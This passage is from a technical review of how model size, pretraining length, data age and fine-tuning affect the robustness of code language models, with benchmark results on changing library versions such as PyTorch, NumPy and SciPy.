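Real networks are not linear, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on images by altering ImageNet to create four shifts. In two of them, the test data contained nothing new. One used a colour tint that matched the label during fine-tuning but not in the test, and the other changed how frequent the classes were. In the other two, the test data included random tints or upside-down pictures, which the fine-tuning set lacked. Pretrained models had close to zero effective robustness on the first pair of shifts but substantial effective robustness on the second. Making the bias stronger or weaker did not change the result.

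They also split natural test sets, such as one made of sketches, by whether each image could pass for an ImageNet photograph, and the same principle seemed to hold. In one practical test, a model that recognises hair colour became more robust after fine-tuning on 64 carefully balanced examples than on all of a large, biased set of celebrity photographs. The small set was enough because pretraining had already provided the variety it lacked.

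The token shift in CodeS fits this account, because it reserves files with tokens that are rare or absent in the training set for testing, and the pretrained models did far better on those files. But CodeS has no shift based on a misleading pattern in the labels, so it can't confirm the other half of the account. The theorem shows only that starting weights matter for unfamiliar inputs, not that they help. Whether they help depends on the pretraining data, which may have included the "unfamiliar" inputs themselves.

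### Number of parameters

The older evidence on model size comes from question answering in English. Awadalla and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the BERT and GPT-2 families, since models in the same family share a design and pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and averaged its effective robustness over 15 other question sets. This average did not correlate strongly with the number of parameters. Encoders, decoders and models that combine the two were also about equally robust when fine-tuned in the same way.

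A team choosing between two sizes of model should still expect the one with the better ordinary score to do better on shifted data, but by no more than the difference in ordinary scores would predict. The comparison also covers only models that are small by present standards. Two of the larger models that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned on few examples, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, were more robust than other models adapted in the same way. The researchers link this to the two models' greater ability to answer without any fine-tuning.

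More recent work suggests that size affects whether a model follows a superficial pattern or does the task. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested successive checkpoints, or saved versions, of the open models OLMo3-7B and OLMo3-32B on prompts where the pattern and the task lead to different answers. In one test, the prompt contains eight examples of short programs that all print 10, followed by a program that prints 35. A model that copies the pattern answers 10. Another test uses simple addition and subtraction problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3, followed by one whose answer breaks the sequence.

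On the arithmetic test, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks stayed stable during this pretraining run. The smaller model more often followed the superficial pattern throughout pretraining. The larger model did the actual task more often but kept returning to the superficial pattern, even late in pretraining.

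Wen and colleagues think that shallow and general ways of solving a problem compete for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which the model uses. One more training step hardly changed the behaviour, which is evidence against ordinary training instability as the cause. In a small experiment, they could also push a model toward either behaviour by choosing its pretraining data. This supports their claim about data, but the competition for capacity remains a conjecture.

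These swings can also affect a model after fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues used their prompts to pick one checkpoint that resisted superficial patterns, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that followed them, at 4.9 trillion. After the same fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. The earlier one also beat the final pretraining checkpoint. Because the researchers deliberately picked a very good and a very bad checkpoint, the gap between two arbitrary ones would usually be smaller.

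The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Awadalla and colleagues measured robustness relative to a model's ordinary score, on questions from new sources, while Wen and colleagues measured raw accuracy on prompts designed to mislead. But the newer results weaken any comparison of two model sizes that uses a single checkpoint of each, because one checkpoint may have come from a bad phase that its ordinary score doesn't reveal. Neither study tests distribution shift in code. Three sizes of Qwen3.5 show a parallel decline on changing libraries, and the age of the data has a stronger effect on larger models, but both findings concern the age of the pretraining data more than model size.

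### Number of tokens

For a given number of parameters, pretraining on more tokens usually makes a better base model (the model before any fine-tuning). But Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that the extra tokens can make the model worse after fine-tuning, which they call *catastrophic overtraining*.

Their main example is OLMo-1B, an open text model with about one billion parameters and public checkpoints. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in its pretraining on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations rated by people, using the learning rate that made each checkpoint best at following instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science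 questions. On these tests, the final checkpoint did only as well as one with half as many pretraining tokens.

The effect of longer pretraining depended on the fine-tuning task. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving that skill, while some general abilities got worse.

Differences in learning rate confound comparisons between the public checkpoints. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and developers usually lower it as pretraining goes on, so later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in tokens. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run.

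They first added random noise to the finished weights, with no fine-tuning at all. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Springer and colleagues call this growing fragility *progressive sensitivity*, and it explains how a better base model can end up worse. If T is the number of pretraining tokens,

loss after fine-tuning = loss of the base model(T) + damage from fine-tuning(T)

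The first term falls as T grows, but more and more slowly, while the second term rises. An invented example shows what happens to the sum:

| Pretraining tokens | Base loss | Damage | Loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 trillion | 2.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 3 trillion | 2.7 | 0.4 | 3.1 |

Pretraining on a second trillion tokens improves the base model by more than it increases the damage from fine-tuning. With a third trillion, the added damage is greater than the improvement, so the fine-tuned model gets worse. This happens earlier in pretraining if fine-tuning changes the weights more, for instance because the learning rate is higher.

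A lower learning rate can therefore delay the problem, but the model may then learn too little of the new task. Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each of six fine-tuning datasets, using models with 30 million parameters, and the results differed between datasets. On Starcoder-Python, a collection of Python code, with enough pretraining the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting web text but not at predicting Python. A team that measures only its target task would miss this damage. Because these models were pretrained on web text, the experiment does not show whether a code model with long pretraining would get worse at Java, for example, when fine-tuned on Python.

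#### Why extra tokens could do harm

Springer and colleagues also prove that overtraining can occur in a simple network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, that learns to multiply its input by a fixed matrix. Each feature of the task corresponds to one of the matrix's singular values, σ₁ > σ₂ > …, which measures the feature's strength. Earlier work had shown that such a network learns features one at a time, strongest first, so longer pretraining adds progressively weaker features.

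Learning the nth feature lowers the loss by σₙ². Now add random noise with variance γ² to every weight in both d × d layers. The noise in each layer gets multiplied by the other layer's weights, so each feature the network has learned makes the noise more harmful, by 2dγ²σₙ in total. In the simplest case, learning the nth feature changes the loss after noise by

(2dγ² − σₙ) · σₙ

The change is negative, meaning the loss falls, as long as σₙ is larger than 2dγ². If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the loss by 7.5, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Every later feature is weaker, so once the loss starts to rise, it keeps rising.

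The argument for fine-tuning is similar. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the strength of a feature from σ to s. This adds roughly (s − σ)² to the pretraining loss, which learning the feature had reduced by σ². If s is more than twice σ, the increase is larger than the reduction, and the network would have done better on its original task without the feature. If pretraining had stopped before the network learned the feature, the feature's strength would have stayed at zero during fine-tuning.

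The proof shows that overtraining is inevitable when the fine-tuning task differs enough from the pretraining task and nothing constrains the weights. It applies only to linear networks whose two tasks share the same underlying features. Large language models may behave the same way, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

#### Objections and replies

Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in models with seven billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because these models had not been trained on enough tokens for their size. OLMo-1B got worse beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter, whereas a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens has had only about 430. If this ratio determines the turning point, the larger model would reach it at around 17 trillion tokens. But nobody has established that it does, and larger models might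 be less fragile for other reasons.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) partly supports progressive sensitivity, using a different measurement. It tests whether a small disturbance during fine-tuning leads to a very different final model. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable in small image models. In language models it did not do so consistently, and sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. However, two fine-tuned models can have very different weights and still be equally good.

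Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, accept the effect but attribute part of it to the learning rate rather than the number of tokens. They fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at a range of learning rates and compared the results at equal loss on the fine-tuning data, so that every version had learned the new task equally well. The versions trained at higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities. Higher learning rates also changed the models' internal representations more for the same progress on the task.

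Rofin and colleagues connect this to *sharpness*, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move. In simple gradient descent with learning rate η, sharpness tends to increase during training until it reaches about 2/η. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the sharpness that training can reach. Lowering the rate toward the end of pretraining could leave the model at a point where even modest fine-tuning steps raise the pretraining loss a lot. They acknowledge that nobody has proved that large language models follow this rule, because their training differs from simple gradient descent, but they cite several experiments consistent with it.

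If they are right, developers could keep adding tokens and avoid much of the harm by changing how they lower the learning rate. The small controlled models of Springer and colleagues are some evidence against this view, because they all ended at a learning rate of zero and still became more fragile with more tokens. But they don't refute it, because a longer run that gradually lowers its rate to zero also spends more steps at low rates, which could make the model sharper. Separating the effect of more tokens from the effect of lowering the learning rate would take long pretraining runs at a constant rate.

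The switch from pretraining to fine-tuning may itself be part of the problem. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, worked with the same OLMo-1B checkpoints and made the switch gradual. Their model at first minimises a mixture of the two losses,

(1 − α) · pretraining loss + α · fine-tuning loss

where α rises steadily from 0 to 1, after which fine-tuning continues as usual. This reduced the harm from overtraining, so the final damage depends on how fine-tuning begins as well as on how long pretraining lasted. The method needs pretraining data, or something close to it, which a team using a model with undisclosed training data would have to approximate.

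## The age of pretraining data and changing libraries

A code model can get a library call wrong because its pretraining data ended before the library changed, so the model has never seen the new call. The data may also include several versions of the library, and the model may fail to tell which call belongs to which version.

NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, illustrates two ways a model can fail when a library changes. Version 2.0, released in June 2024, introduced a function called `trapezoid` to replace the older `trapz`. A model with a 2022 cutoff can't have learned that NumPy has a function with the new name. A model pretrained in 2026 probably had both names in its training data, but if it writes `np.trapezoid` in a project that still uses version 1.26, the program will crash. Newer pretraining data fixes the first failure but not the second, and it could make the second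 more common because each release adds another version to confuse with the others.

### What a year of age costs

Temporal misalignment is the gap in time between a model's training data and its test data. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) introduced *temporal degradation*, the number of points a model loses for each year of misalignment. They kept the test set fixed and varied the age of the training data, because test sets from different years may also differ in difficulty.

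Let S(t′→t) be the score of a model trained on data from year t′ and tested on year t. Then

D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] · sign(t′ − t)

where the sign is −1 if the training data is older than the test and +1 if it is newer. Temporal degradation for year t is the slope of the straight line that best fits D when plotted against t′. The overall figure is the average slope across test years.

Suppose a test from 2016 gives scores of 70, 76, 80 and 74 for models trained on data from 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2018. The values of D are −10, −4, 0 and +6, and the best-fit line through them rises by 2.6 points a year. D counts losses as negative before 2016 and positive after it because the raw scores fall on both sides of that year, and a straight line fitted to them can be almost flat even when the losses are large.

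Luu and colleagues applied the measure to the age of fine-tuning data, using GPT-2. Degradation ranged from 0.26 points a year for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review to 7.72 for predicting a politician's party from a tweet. The label frequencies also changed in the party task. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed.

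Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, extended the measure to pretraining. They pretrained models of 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters on web text with four cutoffs (2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022). For each of five tasks, they fine-tuned every model separately on data from each period and tested each resulting model on every period. To isolate the effect of pretraining, they compared only models with the same fine-tuning and test periods. The table gives temporal degradation in points per year.

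| Task | Age of fine-tuning data, 1.5 billion parameters | Age of pretraining data, 1.5 billion | Age of pretraining data, 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which newspaper published an article | 5.63 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Summarising news | 2.91 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| Party of a tweet's author | 4.93 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Type of a name in a tweet | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Which conference published a paper | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
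| Average | 2.84 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

For the larger models, a year of misalignment in pretraining lowered scores by 0.41 points on average, about a seventh of the drop from a year of misalignment in fine-tuning. At that rate, a model pretrained nine years too early would lose nearly four points.

Fine-tuning on data from the test period did not remove the loss from a mismatched pretraining cutoff. When Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned and tested on newspaper articles from the same period, ending in 2016, the model with the 2016 cutoff scored 89.6%. The models with cutoffs of 2013, 2019 and 2022 scored 87.6%, 84.8% and 86.1%. The two newest models did worst, which suggests that pretraining data from around the time of the test helped more than newer data. But scores did not fall steadily with distance from 2016, and there was only one model per cutoff and size, so some of these differences may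 be due to chance variation between pretraining runs.

The effect was larger in the larger models on four of the five tasks. Longpre and colleagues suggest that very small models lack the capacity to use subtle temporal features. The comparison covers only two model sizes, both small by present standards, and all the tasks are in ordinary English. The loss in performance per year could be quite different for code, because a call to a function that a library has removed doesn't run, whereas the style of a 2013 newspaper is still valid English in 2022.

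### Tweets from the test period

Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, found no clear benefit from more recent pretraining on social media tasks. They fine-tuned ten models on five tasks with tweets, using either older tweets only or the same number of tweets with some from the test period. Including tweets from the test period raised scores by an average of 4.5 points for detecting hate speech, 2.4 for finding names and 1.7 for working out what a name refers to, but only 0.8 for classifying topics, and it made practically no difference for sentiment. The tasks that suffered most from older data were those that depend on particular people and events.

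Some of the models had also been pretrained on text from the test period, but they did not consistently gain less from fine-tuning on test-period tweets than the others did. This suggests that pretraining on newer text had not already solved the problem. For finding names, the relative gain was 3.5% for models whose pretraining covered the test period and 3.8% for the others. For working out what a name refers to, it was 2.1% and 1.9%, and for identifying topics, 2.0% and 0.6%.

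Luu and colleagues had similarly found that continuing to pretrain a model on text from the target period helped a little, but much less than fine-tuning on labelled data from that period.

These results don't really contradict those of Longpre and colleagues, who measured a loss of less than 0.3 points a year on their two Twitter tasks. The oldest model in the tweet study had a cutoff less than three years before the end of the latest test period, so at that rate it would lose under one point. A difference that small would be hard to see among ten models that also differ in size, design and type of pretraining text. Both studies support updating the fine-tuning data first. The larger effect of pretraining age appears only over longer gaps, in a study that controlled everything else.

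### Forward and backward in time

Moving forward in time is harder than moving backward. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, pretrained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year's pages in three collections of web text, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. They measured each model's loss, which is higher the worse it predicts the next token, on every year's pages. Since some years are harder to predict than others, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself:

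excess loss(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here s is the training year and t is the test year. Excess loss grew steadily with the gap between the two years, and it grew faster when the training year came before the test year. Longpre and colleagues saw the same asymmetry, probably because pages from 2024 still include information about the events and software of 2016, but not the reverse. For library calls, having no data on a new version would then do more harm than having less data on an old one.

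Real pretraining data usually includes earlier years too, so a normal model with a recent cutoff should have less trouble with old text than these single-year models. Time is also not the only difference between the years, because Common Crawl, the source of all three collections, started to include many more sites in 2017. The number of different hosts doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

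In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with three billion parameters on Common Crawl's May 2013 collection, the first of 114 monthly collections, then updated them with each following month in turn until July 2024. They tested each version of the models on the official documentation of 11 PyTorch releases and 16 NumPy releases, and on accepted answers from Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, was first released in 2016, while NumPy is much older.

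The table shows how much higher perplexity was than for a model trained from scratch on all the months at once. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The percentages are converted from the published differences in log perplexity. "New data only" means each update used only the current month's pages. "Half old data" means half the data in each update came from earlier months, a technique called replay.

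| Test text and training | Text older than the model's last update | Text from the same time | Text newer than the last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation, new data only | −2% | 0% | +19% |
| PyTorch documentation, half old data | +2% | +3% | +21% |
| Stack Overflow, new data only | +2% | +5% | +15% |
| Stack Overflow, half old data | +3% | +7% | +17% |
| NumPy documentation, new data only | +6% | +7% | +7% |
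| NumPy documentation, half old data | +3% | +4% | +4% |

For PyTorch and Stack Overflow, the models performed much worse on text newer than their training data than on older text, and replaying old pages during training made every result worse. Li and colleagues explain that replay devotes more of the training to pages from before PyTorch existed.

NumPy shows a different pattern. Documentation newer than the model's data was no harder to predict than documentation from the same time as that data, and replay improved all three results. Models trained only on new data got better at NumPy until about 2016, then got somewhat worse until 2024. The most useful web pages for learning NumPy seem to be fairly old. The same seems true of the mathematics questions on a sister site of Stack Overflow, where replay also helped.

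How much a later cutoff helps therefore depends on how fast a library changes and when people wrote most about it. The best mixture of old and new data also differs between libraries, although a single model has to serve them all. However, these results are for perplexity on documentation, and a model may predict the prose around a function well but still get one of its parameters wrong. Li and colleagues tried to build tests based on accuracy but found too little signal at this scale.

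### Test scores also go out of date

The date of a test matters as well as the date of the training data. Thomas and colleagues tested two recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on dated news questions and on predicting the citations of dated scientific papers. Both models did better on later news but worse on later papers. A change in score across test dates can therefore reflect changes in the material as well as the age of the model, and newer models may already have been trained on data from the test period.

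A single average over several years hides such trends. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that can be scored month by month, Thomas and colleagues tried to predict a model's score for the next month. The error more than doubled when they used a score from twelve months earlier instead of one month earlier. Predicting from the latest month alone gave a mean error 45% lower than predicting from the average of all earlier months. Someone choosing a model for code written today should give most weight to its results on the most recent problems.

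### Benchmarks for library versions

In all these tests, newer text replaces older text, but several versions of a library remain in use at once. Cipollone and colleagues collected about 70,000 GitHub dependency files, which list the library versions a project needs, and found that many projects rely on versions well behind the latest one. A model that could use only the newest version of each library would often produce the wrong code for these projects.

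According to Cipollone and colleagues, earlier benchmarks of version-specific code were either broad or precise, but not both. *VersiCode* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers a lot of code but checks answers by matching strings, which doesn't reliably show whether a call is right for a given version. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra and colleagues, 2025) runs the generated programs. This is more reliable, but people have to write the problems by hand, so benchmarks of this kind have covered at most a few hundred breaking changes.

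LibEvoBench uses a table of library functions to generate about 124,000 test items and check the answers automatically, without running any programs. The table records which functions exist, and with which parameters, in each of 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, a library of scientific routines. To build it, Cipollone and colleagues installed every version, listed what it contained, and counted a function as present only if the official documentation listed it too. They marked the 3.4% of cases where the two sources conflicted as unclear.

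The table also divides the functions into two groups. *Stable APIs* have the same signature (name and parameters) in every version covered. *Evolving APIs* have been added, removed or altered, and make up 33% to 71% of the functions, depending on the library. The stable group serves as a control, since its items come from the same releases and use the same prompts.

There are three tasks:

- **API calling.** The model fills in a missing call in real code from a project whose library version is known. In one item, the program prints "Compiling model ..." and the next line reads `model = torch.` followed by a gap. The answer is `compile`.
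- **API identification.** The model gets a description without the name, such as "Compute the inverse fast Hankel transform", and the module it belongs to, `scipy.fft`. The answer is `ifht`.
- **Signature recall.** The model gets a function's full name and a library version, and has to list the parameters from memory.

The API calling task has four forms. In the first, the prompt contains only the code. The second adds a description of the missing function, and the third also includes the library version. The fourth provides the function's name and the version, and the model is scored on the parameters instead.

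#### The composite score

The *Software Evolution Understanding Score* combines the results in one number. For each version, let S be the score on stable APIs and E the score on evolving ones. Their harmonic mean is

B = 2 · S · E / (S + E)

The harmonic mean penalises imbalance. A model with 90 on stable APIs and 30 on evolving ones has an ordinary average of 60 but a harmonic mean of 45. For each combination of library and task, the score is then

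mean of B over versions − 0.5 · standard deviation of E over versions − 0.5 · A

where A is the percentage of *anachronistic* answers on evolving APIs, meaning answers that are right for some other version of the library. The final score averages over all the combinations.

GPT-5.4, for example, scored 92.0 on stable APIs and 86.4 on evolving ones, for a harmonic mean of 89.1. Subtracting 2.0 for variation between versions and 1.0 for anachronisms gives 86.1. The published score, which averages over libraries and tasks at a different step, is 86.0.

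The weights of 0.5 are arbitrary, but the ranking stayed almost the same when Cipollone and colleagues tried 25 combinations of weights between 0 and 1.

#### Results

Cipollone and colleagues tested thirteen models without extended reasoning. These are the averages for seven of them:

| Model | Stable APIs | Evolving APIs | Gap | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
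| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 70.5 | 62.3 | 8.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 | 52.6 |

Every model scored lower on evolving APIs than on stable ones. The gap was small for old library releases and widened toward the newest ones, because scores on evolving APIs fell while scores on stable APIs stayed flat. Cipollone and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested three of the models on three more libraries.

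The three Qwen3.5 models share their design and training procedure, so comparing them is a good test of the effect of size. The larger models scored higher throughout, but all three models' scores fell in parallel from older to newer releases. Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, found that the age of the data matters more for larger models. But their smaller model had only 20 million parameters and was perhaps too weak to benefit from up-to-date data. All three Qwen models are easily strong enough to do so.

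Newer model generations reduced the gap between stable and evolving APIs, though not steadily. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all scored between 71 and 72 on evolving APIs. GPT-5.4 scored nearly 15 points more, while its score on stable APIs rose by only eight. Since OpenAI changed more than the pretraining data between these models, it is unclear from these results how much of the improvement came from newer data.

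Extended reasoning helped somewhat, but it can't recover a fact about a library that the model never learned properly. On PyTorch, the gap for GPT-5.1 grew from 7.5 points at the oldest release to 24.8 at the newest without reasoning, and from 5.2 to 21.7 with reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it grew from 5.6 to 11.5 without reasoning and from 4.7 to 10.9 with it.

#### Naming the version and adding documentation

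Stating the library version in the prompt barely helped. On evolving PyTorch functions, it raised API-calling accuracy by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, and lowered it by 0.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With extended reasoning, the gains were 2.5, 2.8 and 1.7 points, respectively. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the models are largely oblivious to versions.

This conclusion may be too broad, because the comparison tests only the choice of function name. That choice left little room for improvement, since even the weakest models rarely picked a name from the wrong version. Such errors made up about 1% of answers or less for most models and libraries. The version matters more for parameters, but the prompts for the parameter tasks always state it, so nobody knows how much worse the models would do without it. Models still make many mistakes on these tasks even when they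 are told the version.

Adding the function's description, by contrast, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues had removed the function's name, its signature and any mention of versions, so the descriptions told the model only what the missing call should do, which the surrounding code may leave unclear. The gain therefore shows that models have learned many functions they can't predict from code alone, but it doesn't show that documentation solves the problem of changing libraries. Giving a model the real signature from the installed version should help more directly with version errors, but this experiment did not test that.

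Models may also fail to look things up. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 API-calling items on PyTorch, and it never used the tool. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't notice the gaps in its knowledge. The instructions may have contributed, though, because they limited the output to the missing code. A coding agent with more open instructions might search more often.

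#### Missing knowledge or confused versions?

The parameter errors give some idea of how common each of the two failures is. If a model lists a parameter that the function has only in another version, it has probably confused the versions, whereas a parameter that has never existed in any version is more likely invented. For functions whose signature has changed, the table shows both kinds of error as a percentage of all the parameters that two models listed.

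| Library | GPT-5.1, from another version | GPT-5.1, never existed | GPT-5.5, from another version | GPT-5.5, never existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 12.2 | 26.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| NumPy | 6.4 | 9.7 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| SciPy | 10.7 | 29.4 | 4.5 | 16.2 |

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that confusion between versions, rather than invention, drives the decline, but the table doesn't support this for parameters. Models invented parameters more often than they confused versions in all six comparisons, though only just for GPT-5.5 on PyTorch. A few of the invented parameters may be valid, because some functions accept extra parameters that their signature doesn't list. Both kinds of error became rarer on all three libraries between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. On PyTorch, invention fell much faster, so confusion between versions rose from a third of the errors to about half.

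#### Is the cutoff to blame?

The decline toward newer releases could simply mean that the newest ones came out near or after the models' cutoffs. To check this, Cipollone and colleagues grouped releases by how long before or after each model's published cutoff they appeared. They left out the Qwen models, whose cutoff is not public.

Every library release in the benchmark predates the training cutoffs of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (both August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (December 2025). Yet all three models did worse on evolving APIs than on stable ones, and the gap widened toward the newest releases. For models with cutoffs in the middle of the range, scores on evolving APIs fell by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff, then by another 8.3 points after it.

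The cutoff matters, since most of the fall came after it, but it can't explain the earlier decline. Cipollone and colleagues attribute that decline to how much code people had written for each version by the time of training. A function that appeared in 2018 has had years to spread through public projects, while one from a few months before the cutoff has hardly been used. Stable functions don't have this problem, because code for any version calls them the same way. The Dart models that kept suggesting `new` are a similar case, since old examples outnumbered new ones.

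This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, because that would require counting the examples of each version in the training data. Another possibility is that the new functions among a recent release's evolving APIs are more specialised or have less predictable names. Comparing them with the stable APIs doesn't rule this out, because those are different functions. With an open model whose training data is published, researchers could test the first explanation by comparing functions of similar difficulty that appear in the data at different frequencies.

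### Does newer pretraining give robustness?

The case for solving the problem with newer pretraining data rests on four premises:

1. Newer data contains the code that older data lacks.
2. A model does better on code from the periods that its pretraining data covers.
3. This advantage survives fine-tuning.
4. A model that has seen several versions of a library uses the one that a project needs.

If all four hold, a model pretrained on newer data should cope well with changing libraries.

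Newer pretraining data contains newer code, but with a delay because projects are slow to upgrade. The data has few examples of a library version released just before the cutoff, so the published cutoff overstates how well a model covers the most recent versions.

There is good evidence that models do better on the periods their data covers, at least where the material changes quickly. It comes from the single-year models of Thomas and colleagues, the PyTorch and Stack Overflow results in TiC-LM, and the 8.3-point fall after the cutoff in LibEvoBench. NumPy is an exception, because the most useful pages about it are old.

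Longpre and colleagues found that the advantage survives fine-tuning for ordinary text, at about 0.4 points a year in models with 1.5 billion parameters. The tweet study was too short to detect an effect of that size. We don't yet know whether the advantage survives for code. An experiment to find out would pretrain the same model with several data cutoffs, fine-tune each copy on current code, and test it on calls from different library versions. Results from fine-tuning on a given Java version, covered in the next section, address only part of this question.

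The weakest premise is that models use the right version. Even GPT-5.5, whose cutoff is later than every release in the test, lost six points on evolving APIs. When it was told the PyTorch version and asked for the parameters of functions that had changed, it still took 6.3% of the parameters from another version. Newer generations make this mistake less often, so the problem may not be permanent, but a later cutoff alone does not train a model to keep versions apart.

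Even if all four premises held, "robustness" would be a misleading word for the result. Pretraining on data that includes a new library version removes the distribution shift for that version, but it doesn't make the model better at handling versions released after its cutoff. A fair test of robustness would compare an older and a newer model on library versions released equally long after each model's cutoff. LibEvoBench can't be used for this comparison with its strongest models until it adds releases from after August 2025.

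## The amount of fine-tuning

Pretraining can't prepare a model for a private project or for a library version released after its cutoff, so teams often fine-tune on a small sample of the code they care about. More fine-tuning usually makes the model better on code like that sample but can make it worse on other code, which suggests that an intermediate amount is best. The evidence for this is limited, partly because "amount" can mean several things.

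### Four ways to fine-tune more

A team can fine-tune a model "more" in any of these ways:

- **Examples.** It can use more functions, bug reports or other training items.
- **Passes.** It can run the same examples through the model more times. One pass over the whole set is an epoch.
- **Learning rate.** It can make each adjustment to the weights larger.
- **Distance.** It can let the weights end up further from their pretrained values. With θ̂ for the pretrained weights and θ* for the fine-tuned ones, the distance is ‖θ* − θ̂‖, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

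Examples and passes together determine how often training adjusts the weights:

number of updates = examples × passes / batch size

where the batch size is the number of examples behind each update. The number of updates and the learning rate limit how far the weights can travel, but they don't determine the distance, because later updates can undo earlier ones.

Researchers can easily change one of these quantities while believing they have changed another. When Arakelyan and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of CodeT5 on 8, 16 or 32 functions, they ran 500 updates with a batch size of 8 each time. The model could therefore go over each function up to 500 times when there were 8 functions, but only 125 times when there were 32. Their comparison shows the effect of more varied examples with the total amount of training held roughly constant.

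The code studies in this section describe what researchers put into fine-tuning, but none reports how far it moved the model in weight space.

### Feature distortion

Fine-tuning can harm a model on shifted data even when the model works perfectly on its fine-tuning set. *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared adjusting all of an image model's weights with training only a new output layer on top of fixed pretrained features. Across ten datasets, adjusting all the weights gave about 2% higher accuracy on data like the fine-tuning set but about 7% lower accuracy on shifted data.

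They explain this with a two-layer linear model, f(x) = v · Bx, where B turns an input into features and v is the output layer that combines them. Pretraining has produced a good B, but v is new and its first predictions are poor. Fine-tuning then goes as follows:

1. The errors are large, so gradient descent changes v and B at the same time.
2. The changes to B come only from the fine-tuning inputs, so they alter the features of similar inputs and leave those of unrelated inputs alone.
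3. The output layer v adapts to the altered features.
4. An unrelated input still has its old features, but the model now combines them with an output layer that fits the altered ones.

A small invented example shows the mismatch. Suppose a bug detector computes the score v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where x₁ counts unsafe memory reads of a kind found in server code and x₂ counts a kind found in driver code. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1 because the two kinds are equally dangerous. The correct score is 2 for each unsafe read, so the detector only needs v = 2. Fine-tuning starts with v = 0 and uses only server code.

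Training the output layer alone gives v = 2, which is also right for driver code. If training instead adjusts everything in very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, and training ends with v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. Their product is 2, so the detector is right about server code. But b₂ is still 1, so an unsafe read in driver code scores 1.25 instead of 2.

In the one-layer classifier of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning preserves the pretrained weights for unfamiliar inputs, and these weights remain useful. Fine-tuning also preserves them here, but the output layer no longer matches them.

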